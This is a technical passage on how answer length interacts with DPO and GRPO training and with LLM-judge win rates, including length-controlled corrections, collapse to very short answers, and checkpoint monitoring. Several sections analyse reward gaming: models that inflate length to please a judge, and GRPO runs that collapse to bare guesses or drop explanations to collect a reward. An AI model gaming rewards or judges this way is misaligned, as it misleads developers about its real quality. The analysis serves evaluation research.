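Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem, a converted model that tended to repeat itself, and they tried to correct this with training. They sampled 61,600 answers from the model and classed 11.9% as bad because they were repetitive or reached the length cap. They then paired bad answers, as the rejected responses, with clean answers to the same prompts.

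DPO on 4,460 of these pairs lowered the share of bad answers to 7.7%. But accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and mean output length rose from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. A token is one byte here, so these lengths equal roughly 275 and 850 ordinary English tokens.

The training pairs strongly favoured short answers. The rejected response was longer in 99% of them, and the median length was 634 bytes for chosen responses and 4,918 for rejected ones. The model's answers still tripled in length, which counts against the idea that the pairs determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Zhang and colleagues modified the standard DPO loss by dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length and adding a small term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response, but neither change obviously explains the increase.

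Most answers may have stayed about the same length while a minority never stopped. Suppose the runaway answers reached 16,384 bytes, the cap in another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and the rest still averaged 1,198. Then runaways making up 16% of all answers would produce the new mean. Accuracy fell by 17 points, about what you'd expect if those answers never reached a solution. The match could be a coincidence. The share of answers at the cap would settle it, because the mean alone can't show whether a few answers were endless or answers in general got longer.

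Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model before DPO on its own clean outputs, using the shortest correct answers where a problem had a checkable solution. Accuracy after DPO was then 92.7%, which left a gap of 5 points, about three times its sampling error. This fine-tuning directly raises the probability of complete answers, including the end token at the right place, whereas DPO can lower its loss just by making the rejected answers less likely. That difference would explain the recovery, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the new run also used more pairs (7,004) and more training steps.

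A third round shows why a model's reasoning and its final answer need separate measurements. The share of bad answers fell to 0.2%, but the reasoning before the answer also shrank to a median of 28 characters, from 136 and 210 in the earlier rounds. Most of the improvement came from the model hardly reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their practice of picking the shortest answer as the chosen one.

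### Length alone does not rank models

If longer answers always won, or always lost, you could predict win rates from length. The Arena-Hard results of Huang and colleagues show that you can't. They trained from two starting models, an SFT model and the more thoroughly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers with those of an early GPT-4. These are 8 of the 13 models in each group:

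| Method | Win rate from SFT model (%) | Mean tokens | Win rate from Instruct model (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 9.92 | 1,254 | 37.57 | 580 |
| TI-DPO | 10.14 | 1,238 | 38.73 | 585 |
| KTO | 18.28 | 516 | 48.98 | 535 |
| RRHF | 26.00 | 1,506 | 41.91 | 506 |
| CPO | 36.04 | 1,588 | 52.07 | 631 |
| DPO | 38.54 | 921 | 53.98 | 533 |
| SimPO | 47.01 | 796 | 54.94 | 505 |
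| AttentionPO | 49.72 | 1,157 | 52.06 | 553 |

RRHF and SimPO, trained from the Instruct model, differ by one token in mean length and by 13 points in win rate. Among the models trained from the SFT model, TI-DPO and AttentionPO are within 7% of each other in length, and AttentionPO wins five times as often. Across all 13 models in that group, length and win rate are practically uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.04). In the Instruct group the rank correlation is −0.51, so the models with shorter answers tended to do better, although 13 models are too few for a firm conclusion.

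SimPO has ordinary lengths and some of the highest win rates here, so the 14.77 tokens on HH are not typical of the method. Meng and colleagues found the same on AlpacaEval 2, where their SimPO versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B wrote answers averaging 1,833 and 1,825 characters and won 65.9% and 40.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

Huang and colleagues developed AttentionPO, which gives more weight to the tokens that the model attends to when it compares two answers. Its answers are no longer than those of the starting models. But when training starts from the SFT model, they are 236 tokens longer than DPO's and 361 longer than SimPO's, so length could account for part of its lead over those two methods. This contradicts part of Huang and colleagues' argument that the gains don't come from verbosity, which relies on AttentionPO's answers being no longer than those of the starting model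 or the other methods.

A longer answer is also not necessarily more complete. Huang and colleagues read answers from the Instruct group and found that TI-DPO's were simpler and less comprehensive than DPO's and addressed only the core of the query, even though they were longer on average (585 tokens, against 533 for DPO).

### Combining the two measurements

The table below uses the change in mean and median length from the SFT model to the trained model on the same prompts. If the SFT model is the baseline, a win rate above 50% counts as "up". If the baseline is another model, "up" means above the SFT model's own win rate against that baseline. A change within the sampling error counts as no change.

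Each combination of length and win rate can be harmless or harmful, or at least have more than one cause. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B-SFT with DPO, its answers got longer and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 5.09% to 10.66%. Its average accuracy on the five benchmarks also rose by about three points, so the gain was not just verbosity. With the length penalty, the answers became slightly shorter than the SFT model's (250 tokens against 262), but the win rate still rose to 7.47% and the average accuracy by almost three points, so this brevity looks useful. SimPO on HH also combined short answers with a higher win rate, but those answers had lost content.

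One check uses the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

| Win rate | Length | Possible readings | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The answers are more complete, or the judge rewards padding. | Compare the raw and length-controlled win rates, and test accuracy on tasks with known answers. |
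| Up | Down | The model has become usefully concise, or its answers have lost content but still beat a weak or rambling baseline. | Read the shortest answers for missing content, and look at the baseline's length and its share of answers at the cap. |
| Down | Up | Some answers repeat themselves or never stop, or most answers contain padding that the judge dislikes. | Count the answers at the cap and those with repeated passages, then compare the median with the mean. |
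| Down | Down | The answers have lost needed content, or they are sound and the judge prefers longer ones. | Check the answers against a list of required points, and repeat the comparison with a judge prompt that asks for concision. |

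## What length-controlled win rates do with very short answers

The length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's preference for long answers. It works well on models whose answers have ordinary lengths, but it can greatly overstate the quality of a model whose answers are nearly all very short.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction for AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each of the 805 instructions, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but didn't control for length, because human raters also tended to prefer longer answers. This became a problem once developers competed on the public leaderboard, because they could raise a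 model's score by making its answers longer.

To show how large the effect was, Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible:

| Prompt to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| Standard | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Verbose | 64.3 | 51.6 |

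The standard row is 50% by definition because the model is compared with itself. The correction reduced the spread between the concise and verbose versions from 41.4 points to 9.7. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, so this improvement could be due to chance.

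All of this evidence comes from models that still gave fairly full answers. Among the 20 leaderboard systems that Dubois and colleagues list, the one with the shortest answers averaged 478 characters, while a 15-token answer has about 60.

### The regression, term by term

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

$$
P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)
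$$

The subscript $m$ stands for the evaluated model and $b$ for the baseline. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss, and the sum in brackets is the log of the odds of winning.

The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general advantage of one model over the other. It's the same for every instruction.

In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across the instructions. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of two gives 0.96, so extra length matters less and less. The weight $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's choice and is positive if longer answers win more often.

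The instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ values describe how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if the two answers had the same length, and average the predictions:

$$
\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_x\, \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)
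$$

For example, suppose the model term is −0.5, $\phi$ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the log-odds of winning are −0.5 − 0.76 = −1.26, a 22% chance. Without the length term either, they are −0.5, a 38% chance.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties from the whole leaderboard, but they fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model. This keeps old scores unchanged when a new model joins, but it also makes each model's estimate of $\phi$ depend on that model's own 805 comparisons. If these include hardly any answers of the baseline's length, comparisons from other models can't make up for the missing data.

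### Why the correction breaks down

Take an invented model that answers every prompt in 20 characters and wins 10% of the time. Suppose the baseline's answers have 1,600, 2,000 or 2,400 characters, equally often, and take $s$ as 400, the standard deviation of these three lengths:

| Baseline's length | Length difference | Difference divided by $s$ | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | −1,580 | −3.95 | −0.999 |
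| 2,000 | −1,980 | −4.95 | −1.000 |
| 2,400 | −2,380 | −5.95 | −1.000 |

The length term is practically $-\phi$ for every prompt. Write $\theta$ for the model term and leave out the instruction term again. A 10% win rate then requires $\theta - \phi = -2.20$, which is one equation with two unknowns. Each of these solutions fits the data equally well:

| Length weight $\phi$ | Model term $\theta$ | Predicted raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
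|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 10% | 23% |
| 2.20 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 10% | 86% |

The model may be bad at any length, or it may be excellent and lose only because its answers are short. Testing it on more prompts wouldn't show which explanation is right if the answers were equally short.

Software will still return a number, because regularization (a penalty on large weights) picks one of the solutions, but the choice of penalty determines that number rather than the judge's verdicts. With a small penalty on $\phi$ alone, the corrected win rate is about 10%. With equal penalties on $\theta$ and $\phi$, it is about 25%.

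If the short answers win often, the correction can raise or lower their win rate. Lu and colleagues' SimPO model reached a raw win rate of 79% on dialogue. With the same constant length term, a $\phi$ of 1 would give a corrected win rate of 91%, and a $\phi$ of −1 would give 58%.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. To estimate the effect of a treatment, you need both treated and untreated subjects of every kind. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to length control. Each model has to produce both long and short answers, and AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it does.

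D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own example is a model whose answers became too long. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,883 more characters per answer, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points. They found this suspiciously high given the model's results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. The evidence for their suspicion is thin, because the model's best gain was 2.45 points on one version of MixEval-Hard but 5.05 on another, and a different model in the same experiments had a larger length-controlled gain (7.63 points) with only 386 extra characters. However, the positivity requirement doesn't depend on this example, and it applies to very short answers for the same reason.

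D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when the data lack them. This is a useful check on a model with very short answers. If it writes good long answers on request, the evaluator has the missing data, and if it can't, that inability is more important to know about than a corrected win rate.

### The truncation test

Real benchmarks are less extreme than the invented example, because the baseline's answers are short for some prompts. But those are mostly prompts that need only a short answer, so a collapsed model may do well on them and badly on the rest. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

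Dubois and colleagues created a similar pattern on purpose, to see whether someone could cheat the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This mixture had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate without regularization on $\phi$ was 25.9%.

They therefore added a weak penalty on $\phi$, so that the model term accounts for poor performance first and the length term accounts only for what remains. The penalty had no noticeable effect on ordinary models and reduced the score of the truncated answers from 25.9% to 12.2%, which is still more than three times their raw win rate.

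Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter ones. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity is the normalized standard deviation of a model's scores across the concise, standard and verbose prompts.

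| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled, with penalty | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The length-balanced version does worst because a few good long answers can make up half of the score. The length-controlled version is best on the first two measures, so it suits a leaderboard of working models. The last column matters more for a model that might have collapsed.

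### Length and missing content

The correction also has a problem that better data wouldn't solve. It treats the effect of length on the judge as bias, but the judge may rank a short answer lower because it has lost needed content. Removing the effect of length then also removes part of the penalty for the missing content.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested whether length alone raises an answer's win rate with an LLM judge. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the repeated version's win rate against the original fell below 50%, but asking GPT-4 for more detail raised the win rate. They conclude that length affects the judge's choice mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

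They also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare answers. Three models had been told to answer briefly and cover only the most crucial points. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo's standard answer:

| Model, told to be concise | Human raters (%) | Judge, raw (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.67 | 11.10 | 25.73 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.24 | 13.20 | 31.03 |

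Hu and colleagues count these gaps as errors of the length-controlled win rate. That is a little unfair, because this metric estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were as long as the baseline's, while the raters judged the answers as they were. But users will also get the answers as they are, so in all three cases the raw win rate was the better guide to whether the model was fit for use.

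The length-controlled win rate still depends on answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to keep to word limits, then varied only the limit in the prompt. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger model. Some of this range may reflect real differences in quality, since a very tight limit forces the model to leave things out. Even so, a gap of a few points between two versions of a model may be due only to how much they write.

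The same paper proposes adding a word limit to every prompt, so that the judge compares answers written for the same purpose. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. There is no minimum length, so a two-word answer never breaks the rule, but to win it still has to beat a full answer from a strong model.

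### Comparing answers of matched length

For their AdapAlpaca benchmark, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each of the ranges 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference from the same range, so the win rate needs no correction for length afterwards.

Hu and colleagues used this to estimate how much of DPO's gain comes from length. They compared Tulu 2 models before and after DPO, which had increased the average answer from about 190 words to about 275. The last two columns are calculated from their win rates:

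| Model size | Win rate on AlpacaEval, before and after DPO (%) | Win rate at matched length, before and after DPO (%) | Share of gain due to length, in points | Share of gain due to length, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60 → 8.33 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 32% | 47% |
| 13B | 4.35 → 10.82 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 21% | 44% |
| 70B | 7.34 → 15.67 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 16% | 33% |

DPO improved the models even at matched length, so longer answers explain only part of the gain. They account for a sixth to a third of it in percentage points, or a third to almost a half in log-odds, which the regression also uses. Log-odds are probably the fairer scale, because the models start from a higher win rate at matched length, and when win rates are near zero, the same improvement in the odds adds more points to a higher starting rate.

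Both estimates may be too high because the matching is coarse. References in the lowest range average 146 words, and those in the next range average 355. If DPO lengthens an answer from 190 to 210 words, the average length of the references it is compared with more than doubles, which makes the gain at matched length look smaller than it is.

The matching hardly works for very short answers. A ten-word answer falls into the lowest range and is compared with a reference about 15 times as long. This at least avoids the regression's problem, because the answer has to win without any adjustment for length. A true comparison at matched length would need new references of, say, 5 to 50 words. Good references of that length would show how much a competent model can fit into so few words.

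### Corrections in use in 2025 and 2026

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2 as one of 11 benchmarks for models trained with DPO. A model trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o scored lower on it than a model trained on pairs labelled by a simple rule, which always chose the larger model's response. Geng and colleagues think the length correction is the likely reason, because the first model's answers were about 200 characters longer. But the correction removes only the advantage that the regression attributes to length, not a fixed amount for each extra character, so checking this explanation would require the raw win rates.

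The Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark has a similar correction built in. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's verdicts. This gives each language model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths. Length control adds the answers' lengths as another predictor and requires no new answers or verdicts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, used this correction to compare a method for controlling length in training with a version of the training that produced much longer answers. The corrected scores were 17.3 and 16.6 on hard prompts and 48.3 and 46.2 on creative writing, with overlapping error ranges in both cases.

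If a Bradley–Terry fit uses a single length weight for all models, the other models' answers can determine that weight even when one model is always brief. But the corrected score then assumes that extra length would help the brief model as much as it helps the others, which is doubtful if that model can no longer write a full answer.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also controls for length with a logistic regression, to find which features of an answer the judge favors. It keeps each pair's length difference at its observed value instead of setting it to zero. This avoids predicting results for lengths that never occur, but it measures the effect of a feature, such as the answer's tone, not the quality of a model.

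A stricter approach is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) kept only pairs within 3 tokens of each other to check that a new reward model wasn't winning through length. This left 100 to 250 pairs per comparison, and the new reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of them. With so few pairs, the sampling error is three to five points, so the 52% could easily be chance. On a collapsed model, hardly any pairs would remain. The evaluator would notice this at once, whereas a regression returns a normal-looking score whether or not the model has collapsed.

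None of these experiments applied a correction to a model that had collapsed in training. The truncation test comes closest, but it used fragments of good answers, which lost almost every comparison. A collapsed model may write short, complete sentences that the judge likes. A researcher could test that case by refitting the regression for such a model with several penalties on $\phi$ and seeing how far the score moves. The share of the model's answers that are, for example, between half and twice as long as the baseline's would show in advance whether the data can support a correction.

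## Tracking length during training

To see when a model's answers became short and what else changed at the time, developers can run the same tests on every checkpoint, the copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Tests on the finished model alone can't show this. If length falls before accuracy does, the model may be leaving out steps that it needs. If accuracy falls first, the shortening probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

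### What to log at each checkpoint

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length percentiles, share of very short answers, share at the cap | Generate answers to the same held-out prompts with the same decoding settings | Whether most answers changed or only a few |
| Win rate | Use the same baseline, judge and instructions each time | Whether the judge likes the change |
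| Task accuracy | Test on problems with known answers | Damage that the judge misses |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Average the log-ratio of the model's own answers, in total and per token | How far the model has moved |
| Log-probability of chosen and rejected responses | Score held-out pairs, without generating anything | Likelihood displacement, which the DPO loss can hide |

The SFT model supplies the first point on each curve.

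Length can be measured precisely and without a judge. The chosen responses in the HH dialogue data have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, so the mean length of 256 such responses has a sampling error of about 5 tokens, or 6% of the mean. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a sampling error of about 3 points. A doubling of length is therefore clear at the first checkpoint where it occurs, while a five-point drop in win rate may be noise. As a result, length can seem to change first even if both changes began together.

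Total KL divergence can be misleading when answers are short. Suppose a model answers a prompt with "Sure!" almost every time, and the reference model gave that answer a probability of 0.001. The divergence is then about log 1,000, or 6.9. A healthy model that writes 200 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token has a divergence of 20, so the collapsed model looks closer to the reference model. But the collapsed model's divergence per token is about 2.3 (over three tokens, counting the end token), compared with 0.1 for the healthy model.

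### Training curves from a DPO run

Park and colleagues tracked length, win rate and KL divergence over two epochs (passes over the data) of DPO on the HH dialogues, with $\beta = 0.1$. Within the first 10% of an epoch, at most about 17,000 pairs, the answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The win rate against the chosen responses peaked at this point, while length and KL divergence kept rising over the remaining 95% of training.

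Their explanation is that the model quickly learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4, the judge, favours, but failed to learn subtler features of good answers. A second run with a length penalty supports this. Its answers hardly grew, its win rate improved throughout training, and it finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO. The penalty's reported weight was 0.1, ten times the largest value in their other HH experiments, so a milder penalty may not give such smooth curves.

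If the judge rewards length, the win rate should have kept rising as the answers grew, and the explanation doesn't account for why it stopped. Either the answers' quality fell and cancelled out the advantage of length, or the judge stopped rewarding extra length beyond a certain point. The length-controlled win rate at each checkpoint could help show which happened, since it should fall only if quality fell.

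The exact position of the peak is also uncertain. If ten checkpoints had the same true win rate and independent errors of 3 points, the highest measured win rate would on average be 4.6 points too high. Using the same prompts at each checkpoint reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

At the end of training, the penalized model's KL divergence was less than 40% of the standard model's, and its answers were a little over half as long. If the divergence is summed over each answer's tokens, as is usual, the penalized model's divergence per token was up to about 80% of the standard model's. Shorter answers could account for most of the difference in the total, which is another reason to log both the total and the per-token divergence.

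### Reinforcement learning on one harmful example

Reinforcement learning offers clearer curves of answers becoming too short. In one experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the researchers trained a model on a single geometry problem, over and over. In their main setup, the model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, and it wrote eight responses at a time. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. These were the results at the start and end, with accuracy on three sets of maths problems:

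| | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 510.7 | 45.7 |
| AMC accuracy | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| OlympiadBench accuracy | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps. The paper reports that it came before the fall in accuracy and recommends tracking response length as an early warning. This is useful advice, but the evidence for that order comes from one run, and length may seem to fall earlier partly because it is measured more precisely than accuracy. The AMC scores are consistent with a test set of 83 problems, which has a sampling error of about 5 points, so a small early loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect.

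The reward didn't mention length. The problem was hard for the model, which seldom reached the right answer by reasoning. But sometimes it wrote only the number 40, without any working, and this was correct. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct response then gets an advantage of

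$$
\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.33} \approx 2.65
$$

and the others get about −0.38 each. A lucky guess can therefore have a large effect on the model.

GRPO, as the paper defines it, also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a correct 10-token answer gets a weight of 0.265, compared with 0.0053 in a correct 500-token answer. The short answer's tokens are therefore reinforced 50 times as strongly, although both answers earned the same reward.

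The training reward would not have exposed the problem. The researchers trained separate models on ten hard problems, and in seven of these runs the reward reached at least 0.98. MATH-500 accuracy rose in four of the seven and fell in the other three. It started at 64.0% and ended at 71.4% in the best run and 48.0% in the worst, which had a final reward of 1.00.

### Collapses with several rewards

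Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with a cap of 200 tokens. They gave separate rewards for a correct answer, for whole numbers and for using the required tags. When the responses collapsed into short answers, the whole-number reward rose sharply while the tag reward stayed the same.

A long answer that contains a whole number should also earn the whole-number reward, so the reward as described doesn't fully explain the shortening. Perhaps the code checked whether the extracted answer consisted only of digits. If a response had no tags and the code treated all of it as the answer, the model could earn the reward only by leaving out all explanation.

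The collapse may not occur in every run, so one healthy run doesn't show that a training setup is safe. Over three runs with different random seeds, this method's final GSM8K accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 points for the three other methods tested on the same model. The average was 27.5%, almost the same as the untrained model's 27.8%, so it gives little sign of trouble.

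Le and colleagues plotted each reward separately, so they could see which one the model was optimizing. Developers using DPO can similarly plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, as well as the gap between them.

The audio-reasoning paper mentioned earlier, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, describes two ways in which rewards can favour short reasoning. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't require any reasoning, so the model loses nothing by skipping it when it can pick the right option without it. The paper's own method also includes a term that directly rewards brevity:

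$$
R_{\text{length}} = 1 - \frac{\text{reasoning tokens}}{L}
$$

where $L$ is a reference length. A separate reward for meeting a list of quality criteria pushes the other way, and the paper reports that the full method settles at a stable length.

If all responses in a group are correct and meet the same criteria, their rewards differ only in the length term. GRPO divides these small differences by their standard deviation, which magnifies them, so even a length term with a tiny weight can determine the whole update for that group. A small weight therefore doesn't guarantee against a decline to nearly zero, though the formulas don't establish which of the two pressures caused the one observed.

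### Whether the warning carries over to DPO

These collapses can reinforce themselves. When a short response earns a reward, it becomes more likely, so it appears more often in the next groups and earns more rewards. Standard DPO doesn't have this loop, because it trains on fixed pairs and never scores the model's new answers. A two-word answer that isn't in the pairs can become likely only indirectly, for instance if the model generalizes from short chosen responses or if likelihood displacement moves probability towards it.

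DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, which slows further change on that pair. Length may therefore change more gradually than in the GRPO runs. It can still change early, as it did in Park and colleagues' run, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints within the first tenth of an epoch.

The loop can return if developers generate new pairs from the current model between rounds of DPO. Zhang and colleagues did this with their byte-level model, and its reasoning had almost disappeared by the third round. Checking length only after the last round would not have shown when this happened.

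There is less reason to expect length to fall before quality in DPO. The maths model could drop its working and still guess some answers, so accuracy might fall later than length. In a chat, an answer is incomplete as soon as it omits half of the instructions. A sudden drop in length is a good reason to pause a DPO run and read the answers, but quality may already have fallen by then.

### A case where shorter answers came with a higher win rate

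Length can also fall because a model is improving. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, after having GPT-3.5-Turbo improve those responses. They used no preference pairs, and they added random noise to the model's inputs during training, which can improve fine-tuning.

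Zhao and colleagues tracked answer length and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate over the epochs. After an early phase, the answers became steadily shorter while the win rate kept rising. They conclude that the model was learning to structure its answers better, not just to write at length.

Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the model's answers averaged 1,801 characters and won 7.88% of comparisons. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, they averaged 2,478 characters and won 7.83%. Only answers that had reached the lower cap could have become longer. At about four characters per token, each could grow by at most about 8,200 characters, so at least 8% of the answers must have reached the lower cap.

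If more answers reached the length cap in earlier epochs, the model may have improved mainly by learning to stop. This would lower the average length and raise the win rate without shortening ordinary answers. Logging the median length and the share of answers at the cap after each epoch would show whether this happened.

Accuracy also distinguishes this model from the one trained on the geometry problem. Zhao and colleagues' final model averaged 56.5% on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.1% before fine-tuning. They don't report averages from during training, so the order of the changes in accuracy and length is unknown, but there is no sign that the model lost abilities as its answers got shorter. An alarm based only on falling length would have stopped a useful training run.

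### Entropy and top-k probability

Length is also a poor guide to damage within answers of ordinary length. Researchers have proposed two other indicators of over-optimization in DPO-type methods, both calculated from the probabilities of the next token. One is the entropy over the $k$ most likely tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. The other is top-k probability mass, their combined probability. With $p_i$ as the probability of the $i$-th most likely token, they can be written as

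$$
H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i
\qquad
M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i
$$

A fall in either can be a warning. The following invented examples use $k = 3$:

| Change at one position | Three highest probabilities | Entropy $H_3$ | Mass $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| One token dominates | 0.88, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Unlikely tokens gain probability | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
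| End token rises from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.480, 0.288, 0.096 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The model's answers become less varied and may start to repeat themselves when one token dominates, and they become more random when unlikely tokens gain probability. Either change can happen without affecting length, so the two indicators can reveal problems that don't show up in a length curve.

Length is a better warning sign than entropy or mass when answers become too short. If the change in the last row happened at every position, answers would shrink to a fifth of their length, but the entropy would barely change and the mass would fall by only 4 points. If the model becomes almost certain to stop after two words, the entropy at that position falls, but the mass stays high because the end token is now the most likely one.

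Developers can calculate the indicators on held-out chosen responses without generating any text, so they take little enough compute to log between full checkpoints. Using the same responses each time also keeps the number of measured positions constant, whereas the model's own answers would provide only a few once they became very short. Low entropy alone doesn't prove damage, since a model that has correctly learned to answer "Paris" also assigns a very high probability to its next token.

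## When shorter answers are better

A fall in length is often an improvement. Extra text costs money and takes time, and every extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. DPO also tends to lengthen answers, so a model that writes less than a DPO model may only have returned to its length after SFT. Several training methods have cut length by a third or more with little or no measurable loss of accuracy, which is the best argument against treating brevity as a fault.

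Most of this evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their responses contain far more text that can be cut than those of a chat model whose answers average 80 tokens.

### LD-DPO's results

LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues described earlier, has a setting $\alpha$ for how much the longer response's extra tokens count. If the shorter response has $l_p$ tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the longer response's log-probability becomes

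$$
\sum_{t \le l_p} \log p_t + \alpha \sum_{t > l_p} \log p_t
$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is standard DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ the extra tokens don't count at all.

Liu and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of three models on UltraFeedback. They compared LD-DPO with standard DPO, SimPO, SamPO, R-DPO (the length penalty of Park and colleagues) and WPO, which reweights the loss to imitate training on the model's own answers. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

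| Model | SFT tokens | DPO tokens | LD-DPO tokens | DPO length-controlled win rate (%) | LD-DPO length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 208 | 6.70 | 10.37 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 449 | 25.52 | 28.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 144 | 12.58 | 16.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 308 | 40.21 | 44.00 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 155 | 10.20 | 12.14 |
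| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 356 | 35.63 | 40.88 |

LD-DPO had the best score of all the methods for every model, both here and on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues report that its answers were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. They were only 1% to 14% shorter than those of the models before preference training. The results are good evidence that most of the length DPO adds is unnecessary, but they are little help in judging answers far shorter than the SFT model's.

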